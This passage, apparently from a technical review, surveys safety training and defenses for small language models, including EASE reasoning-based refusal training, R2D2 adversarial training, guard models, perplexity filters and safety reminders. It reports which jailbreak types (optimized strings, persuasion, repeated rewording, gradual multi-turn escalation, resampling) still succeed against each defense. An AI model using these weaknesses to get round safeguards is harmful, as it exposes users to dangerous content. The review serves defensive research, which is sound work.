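Models trained specifically to reason were much better teachers than general models such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, even when the general models were prompted to reason step by step. The best teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling its large reasoning model, R1, into a Qwen model. It beat both the 32-billion-parameter version and R1. Shi and colleagues suggest that a small student can't follow a very strong teacher's more complicated reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter teacher did poorly because its reasoning was worse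 and some of its answers were harmful.

In the rest of the first phase, Llama Guard 3 removed examples with harmful answers, and the student trained on what was left. The filter checks only the final answer, so an example with muddled reasoning can pass if it ends in a refusal. That may be why filtering did not make up for the shortcomings of the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

After the first phase, the student reasoned about nearly every request. The second phase taught it when not to. Shi and colleagues gave the original student, from before the first phase, 10,000 disguised harmful requests from the training part of a dataset called WildJailbreak. Llama Guard 3 picked out the requests that got harmful answers, which showed which kinds of disguise the student's existing refusals did not cover. The student then trained on a mixture of 4,250 examples:

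- 1,500 of these disguised requests, with the teacher's reasoning and answer
- 1,000 plain harmful requests, with an immediate refusal
- 1,750 ordinary tasks, with an immediate answer

### What EASE achieved

Shi and colleagues applied EASE to three released models that already refused some harmful requests. They compared it with ordinary deliberative alignment and with refusal training, which used the same harmful requests but left out the reasoning. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak's 2,000 disguised test requests.

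| Student | As released | Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

The paper's main claim is that EASE lowers attack success by up to 17 percentage points compared with refusal training. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2-3B on WildChat, a set of 370 malicious requests that real users sent to ChatGPT, where attack success was 26.1% after refusal training and 8.4% after EASE. There was little room to improve on 313 plain harmful requests, because the released models answered only 7 to 15 of them harmfully. The EASE models answered 1 to 3 harmfully.

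The EASE models also resisted three kinds of attack that were not in their training, including one in which another model keeps revising the request. These attacks succeeded 12 to 44% of the time against the released models and 0 to 6% against the EASE models. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each test used about 50 requests. The exact figures are therefore imprecise, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

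The second phase saves computation by shortening answers, but it doesn't seem to add safety. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 6.5% on WildJailbreak, about the same as with it. Answers to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, averaged 272 tokens without the second phase and 31 with it. Safety also depended on the choice of disguised requests. The attack success rate was 10.2% when the researchers picked them at random instead of using the ones the student had failed on.

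The claimed saving of up to 90% is also for HellaSwag, where the smallest model used 31 tokens per answer, down from 317 with ordinary deliberative alignment. At 52 tokens a second, the speed Google measured for Gemma 4 E2B on a phone, that would cut the time per answer from about six seconds to 0.6. The saving was smaller on mathematics problems (15 to 33%) and on the three sets that contain disguised or real-world malicious requests (28 to 51%).

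EASE barely affected the models' ordinary abilities. Across three models and three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, it changed scores by between −1.1 and +0.5 percentage points, while refusal training lowered them by as much as 4 points. But none of these tests contains harmless requests that look harmful, so they don't measure whether EASE causes over-refusal.

Another weakness of EASE's design is that the model has to detect that a request may be a disguised attack before it starts to reason, so it relies on the same quick recognition as shallow training. The EASE models never reasoned on ordinary tasks and did so on 78 to 81% of WildJailbreak requests. Most of the remaining requests still got safe answers, but a new disguise that looks like an ordinary task might never trigger the reasoning.

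### Does the best teacher depend on size?

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the claim about teachers more broadly. They used seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters as teachers, and six models with 0.5 to 14 billion as students. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak for the four small students after SFT on each teacher's reasoning. All the teachers except QwQ are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

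| Teacher | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 18.7% | not given |
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.4% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 16.4% | 21.9% | 21.4% | 24.3% |
| Llama 8B | 11.6% | 26.5% | 11.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 14.0% | 20.8% | 44.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 15.4% | 24.0% | 25.6% | 27.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 37.6% | 67.3% | 20.4% | 44.3% |
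| Llama 70B | 13.7% | 18.8% | 47.3% | 20.3% |

No teacher size is best for every student. The 8-billion-parameter teacher produced the safest version of Llama-3.2-1B but one of the least safe versions of Gemma-3-1B. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students were not consistently safer.

The two teachers with 32 billion parameters are the clearest evidence against a rule based on teacher size. Both started from the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B. Yet after learning from QwQ, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an attack success rate of 67.3%, worse than before training, compared with 24.0% after learning from the other teacher. The students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters also solved only 4 to 6% of the problems in a standard mathematics test after learning from QwQ. Something about QwQ's reasoning, perhaps its style or length, evidently suited them badly.

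Shi and colleagues based their recommendation in EASE on a single student, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For that student, Pathmanathan and Huang also found the 14-billion-parameter teacher better than the 32-billion-parameter one from the same family. But the 70-billion-parameter teacher, which Shi and colleagues did not try, was at least as good, and the 7-billion-parameter one was nearly as good. The EASE result was also less precise, because with 250 test requests, a gap of up to about 6 percentage points between two teachers could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang used 2,000 requests in this test and 1,718 more in two others.

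The attack success rates can't be compared between the papers. Both teams tested the released Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same collection of 1,405 jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, but Shi and colleagues measured 8.4% and Pathmanathan and Huang measured 41.9%. The teams must have run the model differently, for example with different sampling settings or prompt formats, so comparisons within each paper are more trustworthy.

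Shi and colleagues' results therefore support using the 14-billion-parameter teacher for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not a general preference for teachers of that size. A developer with a different student would do better to try several teachers on a sample of the data. For Llama-3.2-1B, EASE's choice of teacher raised the attack success rate from 18.7% to 44.1% in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment. All seven teachers in that experiment were reasoning models, so its results do not contradict Shi and colleagues' other finding, that reasoning models make better teachers than general ones.

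Very small teachers can also harm a student's general ability, which safety tests alone would not detect. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 45.9% of the mathematics problems after learning from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, but only 20.0% after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Even the 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its general ability when it learned from the smallest teacher.

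### Unsafe answers and the original model

A student model that has learned to reason can still reason its way to a harmful answer. In one of Pathmanathan and Huang's examples, a user asks for help making a virus deadlier in a science-fiction story. After deliberative alignment, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused in one sample. In another, it applied the policy on harassment and concluded that it could answer because the request contained nothing hateful.

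Such inconsistency was common. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had drawn a harmful first answer got safe answers more than half the time. A user who gets a refusal may therefore be able to get a harmful answer just by asking again.

Pathmanathan and Huang trace the harmful answers to the student as it was before the reasoning was added. They compared the two versions' activations at the last token of each answer, using cosine similarity:

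s = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖).

Here h is the vector of activations in one layer of the trained student, and h₀ is the corresponding vector in the original. The similarity s is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity tended to be higher for unsafe answers, which suggests that training changed the model less in those cases.

To choose an answer, the system writes eight and keeps the one with the lowest similarity. Averaged over all teachers and students, this cut attack success rates by a relative 28 to 35%, depending on the test. But for Llama-3.2-1B with the 14-billion-parameter teacher, the rate on WildJailbreak rose from 44.1% to 49.1%. The method also lowered scores by an average of 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, and writing eight answers instead of one takes a lot of computation for a phone.

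The similarity measure suggests that the harmful answers come from the original model, but it doesn't prove it. Training taught the student to refuse, so refusals will naturally differ most from what the original would have written. Pathmanathan and Huang also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and this may have left more of the old behavior in place than retraining the whole model would. However, they found that the same selection method made little difference to models with ordinary instruction training, so the effect seems connected to the added reasoning.

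### Comparing reasoning with other training methods

In September 2026, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared three ways of teaching the same base models to refuse: plain SFT, SFT on examples with reasoning, and ORPO. ORPO is a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no frozen copy of the starting model. The base models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, more than small language models have. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety-related ones.

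| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
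| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models, most of all in Gemma. It also helped against StrongREJECT, which here mixes plain requests with six well-known kinds of jailbreak. But it did little against WildJailbreak, where EASE had helped a lot, probably because EASE's students learned from thousands of jailbreak requests, while these models learned from a general safety dataset and had less practice reasoning about disguised requests.

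ORPO was the most effective at stopping attacks, but it used a different training set of 11,179 requests, so some of its advantage may come from the data.

To examine how each model produces refusals internally, the study also computed a refusal direction for each version, much as in the *RAS* method. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after training with reasoning. Reasoning examples therefore seem to change how a model refuses as well as how often.

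The researchers wanted a safe model to have three properties:

- **Spread-out refusals.** Refusing should not depend on a few components that someone could disable. In Llama after plain SFT, a single attention head, one of the small units that move information between tokens, had the largest effect on refusals.
- **Separate safety and ability.** Strengthening refusals should not make the model less capable. When the researchers added the refusal direction to Llama's activations, accuracy on a knowledge test fell from around 30% to between 0 and 4%, whichever training method they had used.
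- **Easy correction.** A small, local change should be able to fix a fault. Adjusting single attention heads in Llama and Gemma did not improve safety, and at high strength it made Llama repeat one word.

No method gave a model all three properties. Training with reasoning came closest in Gemma, where adding the refusal direction to a few layers cut attack success from 36.0% to 17.2% without hurting accuracy. However, the model has to write out its reasoning every time. ORPO left Gemma with too many needless refusals. The researchers call this a trilemma, but they tested only three methods at one model size, which doesn't establish that the properties conflict.

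They also did not try combining reasoning with preference training. The nearest substitute is Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment with reinforcement learning after SFT, which had mixed results. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the extra stage lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 26.5% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B but raised it from 11.0% to 34.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Llama Guard 3 supplied the reward during training and also scored the test responses, which could make Qwen's improvement look larger than it is but can't explain why Llama got worse.

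## Adversarial training and guard models

Training a small model to reason about safety helped most when the training data contained many disguised harmful requests. Adversarial training goes further by generating new disguises during training that target whatever the model currently fails to refuse. Developers can also protect a model without changing its weights, either by using a guard model to screen prompts and answers or by altering the prompt.

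### The adversarial training loop

Microsoft's break-fix cycle and Self-MOA already alternate between attack and repair. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training run:

1. An automated attack searches for inputs that make the current model answer harmful requests.
2. The developer trains the model to refuse those inputs.
3. The attack searches again, since many of its old inputs no longer work.
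4. The loop continues until the attack rarely succeeds.

The aim is to make the following quantity small, averaged over harmful requests x:

max L(a(x)), taken over all disguises a in the set A.

The set A contains every disguise the attack can produce, a(x) is the request x in disguise a, and L is the SFT loss for a refusal. The maximum is reached at the disguise that makes a refusal least likely. In practice, the search only finds good candidates for that disguise.

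Wang and colleagues tested a version of adversarial training called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which keeps a pool of jailbreak prompts and updates them as the model changes. They filled the pool using an attack that combines a long fixed template with an optimized string of text. In their timings, this attack took almost nine minutes per question when started from scratch, so reusing old prompts saves a lot of computation.

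After adversarial training with R2D2, the average attack success rate over 12 tests fell from 58% to 10% for three models that had been easy to attack: H2O-Danube3-500M, StableLM-2-1.6B and H2O-Danube3-4B. The table breaks this down by type of attack. The "before" column averages the three models' published results.

| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long template with an optimized string (used in training) | 49% | 0% |
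| Long template, varied automatically | 52% | Near zero |
| Optimized string alone (four methods) | 61% | Near zero |
| Persuasion | 50% | 19% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 81% | 21% |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | 43% | Nearly unchanged |

The formula helps explain this pattern. Training lowers the loss only for disguises in A, and here A contained long templates with odd strings attached. A model can do well on these by learning to refuse anything that looks like them, which also stops attacks with similar templates or strings. It doesn't need to recognize a harmful goal in ordinary language. In a conversation that escalates gradually, the early messages look harmless and no single message resembles the prompts in the pool.

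A developer could add escalating conversations to the pool, though Wang and colleagues did not try this. In the same timings, each conversation took about a minute and a half to produce, less time than the template attack, but a large model had to play the attacker. Their tests also used only harmful questions, so they can't show whether R2D2 made the models refuse more harmless requests, such as long prompts with unusual formatting.

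### How guard models work

A guard model is often a language model fine-tuned to classify text. Llama Guard, for example, reads a prompt, with or without an answer, and writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the category of harm. The app then decides whether to block the text. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for commercial AI agents, attributes most of the guard's delay to reading the prompt, because writing a one-token verdict takes almost no time.

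Guards can be much smaller than general models because they do only one job. Meta shrank one guard from 2.8 GB to 0.44 GB (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*). Its output layer computed a score for each of about 128,000 tokens, although a verdict uses only 20 of them. Keeping just those 20 cut the layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000. Meta also removed 4 of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the rest, stored the weights at 4 bits and trained the result to match an 8-billion-parameter guard.

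The usual measure of a guard's accuracy is F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and R (recall) is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The table gives Meta's results on its own test set.

| Guard | Size | F1, English | False positives, English | False positives, eight other languages |
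|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 2.3 to 6.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% | 1.2 to 11.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 7.2 to 13.5% |

Compressing the 1-billion-parameter guard model did not worsen its performance in English, but false positives rose in six of the eight other languages and stayed the same in two.

A false positive rate of 8.4% is high for a guard that checks every message. If 10 out of 1,000 prompts are harmful, the guard would block about 83 harmless prompts to catch at most 10 harmful ones. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, because everyday prompts are probably easier to classify than those in Meta's test. A guard's false positives also add to the model's needless refusals. If the model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and the guard independently blocks 8.4%, together they reject about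 13%.

### Why two tests of guards disagree

Yi and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3-8B in front of four small models and tested two attacks, one using an optimized string and one using a fictional scenario. The guard cut the attacks' success rates from 20 to 80% down to 0 to 2%. Wang and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3-1B in front of all 59 of their models, and success rates for most attacks fell by only about half.

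The larger guard is more accurate, but the gap in Meta's test is too small to account for this. A larger guard does not always detect more. In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), Llama Guard 3-1B detected 76% of about 100 security threats to apps, while the 8-billion-parameter version detected only 33%. That test covers different threats from the jailbreak studies, and a detection rate doesn't show how many harmless prompts a guard would block.

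The choice of questions probably matters more. Wang and colleagues' smaller guard let through at least 34 of the 70 undisguised questions, since one version of TinyLlama still gave harmful answers to that many with the guard in place. The question set covers political lobbying, government decisions and financial advice, and a guard trained mainly on more obvious harms may classify many such questions as safe.

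Yi and colleagues used the same guard to filter prompts and judge answers. If the guard misclassifies a harmful prompt as safe, it may do the same with the answer, and the attack then counts as a failure. Some of the drop in attack success to near zero could therefore come from harmful answers the guard missed. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

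They also report that the guard reduced the success of the attack with a long template and an optimized string by only 2%. This figure is doubtful because, for more than half of the 59 models, the guard's published success rates for this attack and for repeated rewording match those of a different defense, a safety reminder in the prompt, to three decimal places. The researchers may have copied some results into the wrong table. Among the models whose figures differ, the change in the template attack's success rate with the guard ranges from a drop of 47 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B to a rise of 13 for two Qwen models.

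At 16 bits per weight, the 8-billion-parameter guard takes up 14.9 GB, several times as much as the models it protected, so the results with the smaller guard are more relevant to phones. Yi and colleagues' result is more useful to a company that runs a small model on a server with memory to spare.

### Guard models in 2026

*Paved with True Intents* (June 2026), a study of how to train guard models, compared several existing ones on five test sets. The times in the table come from a server that processed all the prompts as one batch, so they show relative processing time rather than how long a user would wait.

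| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety | 4 billion | 0.809 | 8.2 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.804 | 6.5 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.691 | 7.4 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 0.709 | 53.2 ms |
| GPT OSS Safeguard | 120 billion | 0.807 | 24.7 ms |

The smallest guard in the table scores as well as the largest on F1, but F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a guard makes. A guard with an F1 of 0.81 could catch 95% of harmful prompts but be wrong in 29% of the cases it flags. Another with the same score could let more harm through, catching only 71% of harmful prompts, but annoy users less because only 5% of the cases it flags are false alarms. A developer choosing a guard therefore needs to know its false positive rate on the kind of prompts the app receives.

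NVIDIA introduced a newer 4-billion-parameter guard in August. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) write in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that it checks text and images in 12 languages and can follow a developer's own rules. They describe it as broadly competitive with more specialized guards. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would need about 2 GB, as much as many of the models it might protect on a phone.

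Encoders are an alternative that needs less compute. They read the whole text and output labels directly instead of writing a verdict token by token. On one set of prompts, the compact encoders in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reached an F1 of 80.2 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for WildGuard and 77.2 for Llama Guard 3. They did worse at judging answers and handling other languages. The smallest guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) needs 1 GB of memory and 8 milliseconds per prompt on a powerful server chip.

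In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) ran a far smaller encoder on three ordinary phones. It has 15 million parameters, which take up about 30 MB at 16 bits, and it added about 135 milliseconds per prompt. On the researchers' own dataset, it correctly classified 97.75% of prompts as ones the model should or should not answer. In a separate test with seven small models, it removed at least 87% of unsafe answers on average. All the prompts in that test were harmful, so it didn't measure how many ordinary requests the filter would block. Still, the filter's memory use and delay are low enough for almost any phone, which makes a small filter like this a more realistic default than a guard with billions of parameters.

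### Filtering, rewriting and reminders

Some defenses need no model trained to recognize harm. A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds very unlikely, such as the strings that optimization attacks add. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute

PPL = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier tokens))

for every stretch of L = 10 tokens, and blocked a prompt if any stretch scored above a threshold. Averaging over the whole prompt could hide a short odd string inside a long natural text.

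The filter cut the success rate of one leading optimization attack to nearly zero and also caught many long templates. It had almost no effect on persuasion or repeated rewording, because those attacks produce natural sentences. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to let plain harmful questions pass, so the filter offers no protection against direct requests. It might also block harmless prompts to which GPT-2 assigns low probability, such as computer code or text in another language.

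Input rewriting changes the prompt to disrupt an attack. Retokenization, for example, splits words into unusual pieces. It lowered the average success rate of most attacks to nearly 20%, but partly by making prompts harder to interpret. MobiLlama-1B misinterpreted "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant answer. Retokenization could cause the same kind of error on legitimate questions.

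Rewriting a harmful request can also lead a model to answer it when it would otherwise have refused. StableLM-Zephyr-3B gave harmful answers to 21 of the 70 plain questions, and to 33 after retokenization, probably because the altered text looked less like the requests it had learned to refuse.

Yi and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses. The success rate of the optimized-string attack on TinyLlama fell from 72% to 20%. In the other seven combinations of model and attack, it fell to between 0 and 12%. But SmoothLLM multiplies the computation for each request, because the model has to answer every copy.

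The simplest of these defenses is a safety reminder, in which the app adds a sentence before and after the user's request telling the model to answer responsibly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the success rate of each attack fell by at most 16% on average, but the effect depended on the model family. The rate fell to between 54 and 86% of its original level in families with good safety training and hardly changed in weaker families.

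Under one optimized-string attack, a reminder to be responsible cut Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers from 70% to 13%, while MobileLLaMA-2.7B's rose from 60% to 80%. Some models repeated that they should be responsible and then gave the harmful answer anyway. A reminder makes a model more likely to use refusals it has already learned, but it can't replace safety training the model never had. This may also be why a system prompt worked so well for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, which had extensive safety training.

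### What defenses cost on a device

Wang and colleagues measured the cost of each defense on a server with large graphics processors.

| Defense | Added delay | Added memory |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 7.5 ms | 563 MB |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 3.3 ms | 2,886 MB |
| Retokenization | 29.6 ms | 8 MB |
| Safety reminder | About 0 | 0 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 0 |

The memory figures are a reasonable guide to what a phone would need if it stored the weights at the same precision. Llama-3.2-1B took 2.85 GB in the same setup, so adding the guard would double the requirement. The delays would be much longer on a phone. When Fedorov and colleagues ran Meta's compressed guard on a Motorola Razr's main processor, the first token took up to 2.5 seconds, a delay users would notice before every answer. R2D2 adds no memory use or delay on the device because all of its computation takes place during training.

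A guard that checks only the prompt misses harm that first appears in the answer, while checking the finished answer catches more but makes the user wait until it is complete. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks the text as the model generates it. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the safeguard raised the total time from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or 12%, and delayed the first token by only 24 milliseconds. But if the app displays text immediately, the user may read part of a harmful answer before the safeguard flags it.

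Phone agents, which operate apps on a user's behalf, also need checks at every step. *MobileGrail* (2026) runs a compact guard for these agents on a recent phone chip. The guard takes screenshots and the last three steps as input, and uses 8-bit or 4-bit weights to save memory.

Several checks that each need little compute can work better together than separately. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system built around a small model that screens the request, decides how to handle it, retrieves documents to support an answer, and checks the result before release. The final check made the right decision 96.0% of the time when it could use the retrieved documents and 69.5% when it could not. A developer who adds a guard should therefore give it access to what earlier checks found.

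Later fine-tuning can weaken or undo a model's safety training. A separate guard would still work after such a change, but anyone who runs an open model on their own device can leave the guard out.

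## The same safety training at different model sizes

When a model runs without a separate guard model, its safety depends on its training to refuse harmful requests. Developers often develop a safety training recipe on one model and apply it to other sizes, as Microsoft did with Phi-3. If the recipe works less well on smaller models, their users get less protection than tests on a larger model suggest.

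### Why the recipe has to stay fixed

Two released models of different sizes usually also differ in their data and training methods, and often in their developers. These differences can matter more than size. MiniCPM-2B, for example, became much less safe after DPO, although its number of parameters stayed the same. Someone comparing released models could easily mistake such an effect for an effect of size.

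The best-controlled test trains models of every size on the same requests and example answers, using the same method. Ideally the models also share their pretraining data, because safety training builds on what a model learned from it. Few researchers can afford to pretrain several models, so most start from a released family, whose members may differ in more than size.

Researchers can then give each model the same amount of training and compare how safe the models become, which shows what happens when a developer reuses a dataset on a smaller model. Alternatively, they can set a safety target and measure how much more training data a smaller model needs to reach it.

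### Anthropic's test with 324 attackers

Anthropic ran the first large test of this kind. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. There were four types of model at each size:

- a plain language model, shown one example conversation so that it would act as an assistant
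- a prompted model, shown 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior
- a best-of-16 model, in which the prompted model wrote 16 answers and a reward model picked the least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF to score well with the same reward model

The researchers assigned workers to models at random, without telling them which model they had. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A reward model also scored every answer for harmlessness, and the researchers recorded the worst score in each conversation.

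Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, as measured by the reward model's scores. The other three types of model showed no trend with size. This suggests that the same RLHF recipe works less well on a small model, but the evidence has two weaknesses.

The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. These ratings were subjective, and when three reviewers also rated a sample of the conversations, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But each RLHF model faced at least 2,292 attacks, enough for much of the noise to average out, so a large effect of size should still have been visible. The reward model's scores are also a biased measure of RLHF, because RLHF trains a model to maximize them. Some of the apparent gain in safety may only mean that larger models learned to score better.

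The other weakness is that each RLHF model learned from a reward model of its own size. The 2.7-billion-parameter model therefore had both less capacity and a smaller reward model, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that this pairing was arbitrary. Using a large reward model for the small model, as Bai and colleagues did, might remove part of the disadvantage. The experiment also covered only three sizes, which is too few to identify a clear trend according to Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

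The best-of-16 models were the hardest to attack at every size, although RLHF matched them at 52 billion parameters. This is encouraging for small models because the prompted model could already write harmless answers at 2.7 billion parameters, and a reward model of the same size could pick them out. The small reward model is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason RLHF did worse at that size.

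However, the best-of-16 models tended to avoid harm by being evasive, so some of their safety probably came from giving fewer useful answers. The method is also badly suited to a phone, which would have to generate 16 answers to every message and store a second model as large as the first. RLHF needs a lot of computation during training but adds none when the model is used.

### Phi-3 at three sizes

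Microsoft's Phi-3 models are more recent, and one is small enough to run on a phone. The table gives their scores from the simulated hostile conversations in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. Lower is better in every row. The last column adds Phi-2, an older Microsoft model that refuses almost nothing on XSTest.

| Test | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 7B | Phi-3 14B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing harmful content (severity 3 or more) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
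| Summarizing harmful content (severity 3 or more) | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| Jailbreaks (severity 1 or more) | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| Giving out protected third-party content (severity 1 or more) | 24.0% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 24.0% |
| Straying from the source text (0 to 4) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.48 |

The three Phi-3 models score almost the same on the four measures of harm, and the smallest scores best on two of them. Only the last row improves steadily with size. It measures whether answers stick to the information in the prompt, which tests ability more than refusal.

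Phi-2, which refuses almost nothing, is only 2.7 percentage points worse than the smallest Phi-3 model on jailbreaks and matches it on third-party content. Tests that barely separate these two models are unlikely to detect a modest difference between Phi-3 sizes. The first row is better evidence, because all three Phi-3 models produced harmful content much less often than Phi-2. On that task, the recipe seems to have worked about as well at 3.8 billion parameters as at 14 billion.

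The recipe may also have favored the smallest model, because the red team aimed its repeated attacks at Phi-3-mini. Faults present only in the larger models could have gone unnoticed.

Recognizing harm did depend on size. On ToxiGen, which here tests whether a model can detect hate speech, the scores were 0.76, 0.83 and 0.86 from the smallest model to the largest. A small model can apparently learn to avoid writing harmful text, at least when requests resemble its training data, without becoming equally good at recognizing it.

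### Below four billion parameters

The Phi-3 results don't cover models with a few hundred million parameters. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, so they controlled pretraining as well as safety training.

Li and colleagues tested a method called safety reflection. A 0.6-billion-parameter guard model inserts a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each short segment of the training text. The model being trained learns to generate these labels too, and to stop after labeling its own text unsafe. They compared models that learned this during both pretraining and SFT with models that learned it only during SFT.

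Models trained only during SFT were worse at classifying text as safe or unsafe at every size, but they improved rapidly with size. The researchers suggest that a larger model can learn more from the limited range of harmful material in SFT data. Pretraining data is far more varied, which helps make up for a small model's disadvantage. At 1.7 billion parameters, starting in pretraining raised the share of unsafe answers the model recognized from 80% to 91%. Models that started in pretraining also had the lowest attack success rate at all four sizes.

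Plain requests were much easier. After ordinary pretraining and SFT, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave almost no harmful answers to them. Even models with 135 million parameters learned to refuse them in an artificial setting where all the text came from templates about drugs and their effects. This is a much simpler task than recognizing harmful requests in ordinary language.

Very small released models don't always refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues put plain harmful questions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model refused 56% of them and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98%. Only the models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90%. Alibaba may not have trained every size in the same way, so the gap may not come from size alone.

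Safety reflection has a serious weakness for open models. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model on harmful examples, its attack success rate stayed at 7% if the developer controlled the fine-tuning and how the model ran, but rose to 79.5% without that control. Starting safety training earlier can therefore help a small model resist attacks from users, but it doesn't protect against an owner who retrains the model.

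Safety training may produce some behavior only in larger models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares five training recipes at 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Resistance to jailbreaks improved at both sizes. But at 3 billion parameters, one recipe also led the model to rank values much as leading large models do, with an overlap of 0.69, compared with 0.51 expected by chance. At 1.7 billion, every recipe scored below chance, between 0.36 and 0.39. A developer who tested only for jailbreaks would have missed this difference.

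### When the smaller model ends up safer

The same training can also leave a larger model less safe than a smaller one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* removed the existing refusals from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, then trained all three using ordinary DPO with the same preference pairs and settings. On three sets of harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers 33% of the time, while the smallest did so less than 10% of the time.

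A staged version of DPO removed most of this difference. It sorts the pairs by how close the untrained model's answer is to the safe one, and trains on the easy pairs first. After each of three stages, the current model becomes the new reference model. The rate of harmful answers stayed between 2% and 8% at every size. Staged DPO improved on ordinary DPO by 29 percentage points for the largest model, but by only 1.6 for the smallest.

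The researchers suggest that larger models are more dangerous when their safety training is poor. The training settings could also explain the gap between the sizes, because the experiment used LoRA, and settings that change a 1.7-billion-parameter model thoroughly may be too weak for an 8-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single training run. In the same paper's main experiments, rates for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO varied by 5 to 10 points between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the sizes is larger than that.

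This result seems to contradict Anthropic's, but the two experiments used different methods and measures. Together they suggest that no general rule connects size with the outcome of safety training. A developer can't assume that a recipe tested on a large model will work less well on a small one, or that it will work equally well.

### Measuring the effort to reach a target

In October 2026, Canale took the other approach, which was to fix a safety target and measure the effort needed to reach it. Canale calls this effort the "alignment burden" and models it as

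B(N) = a · N^α,

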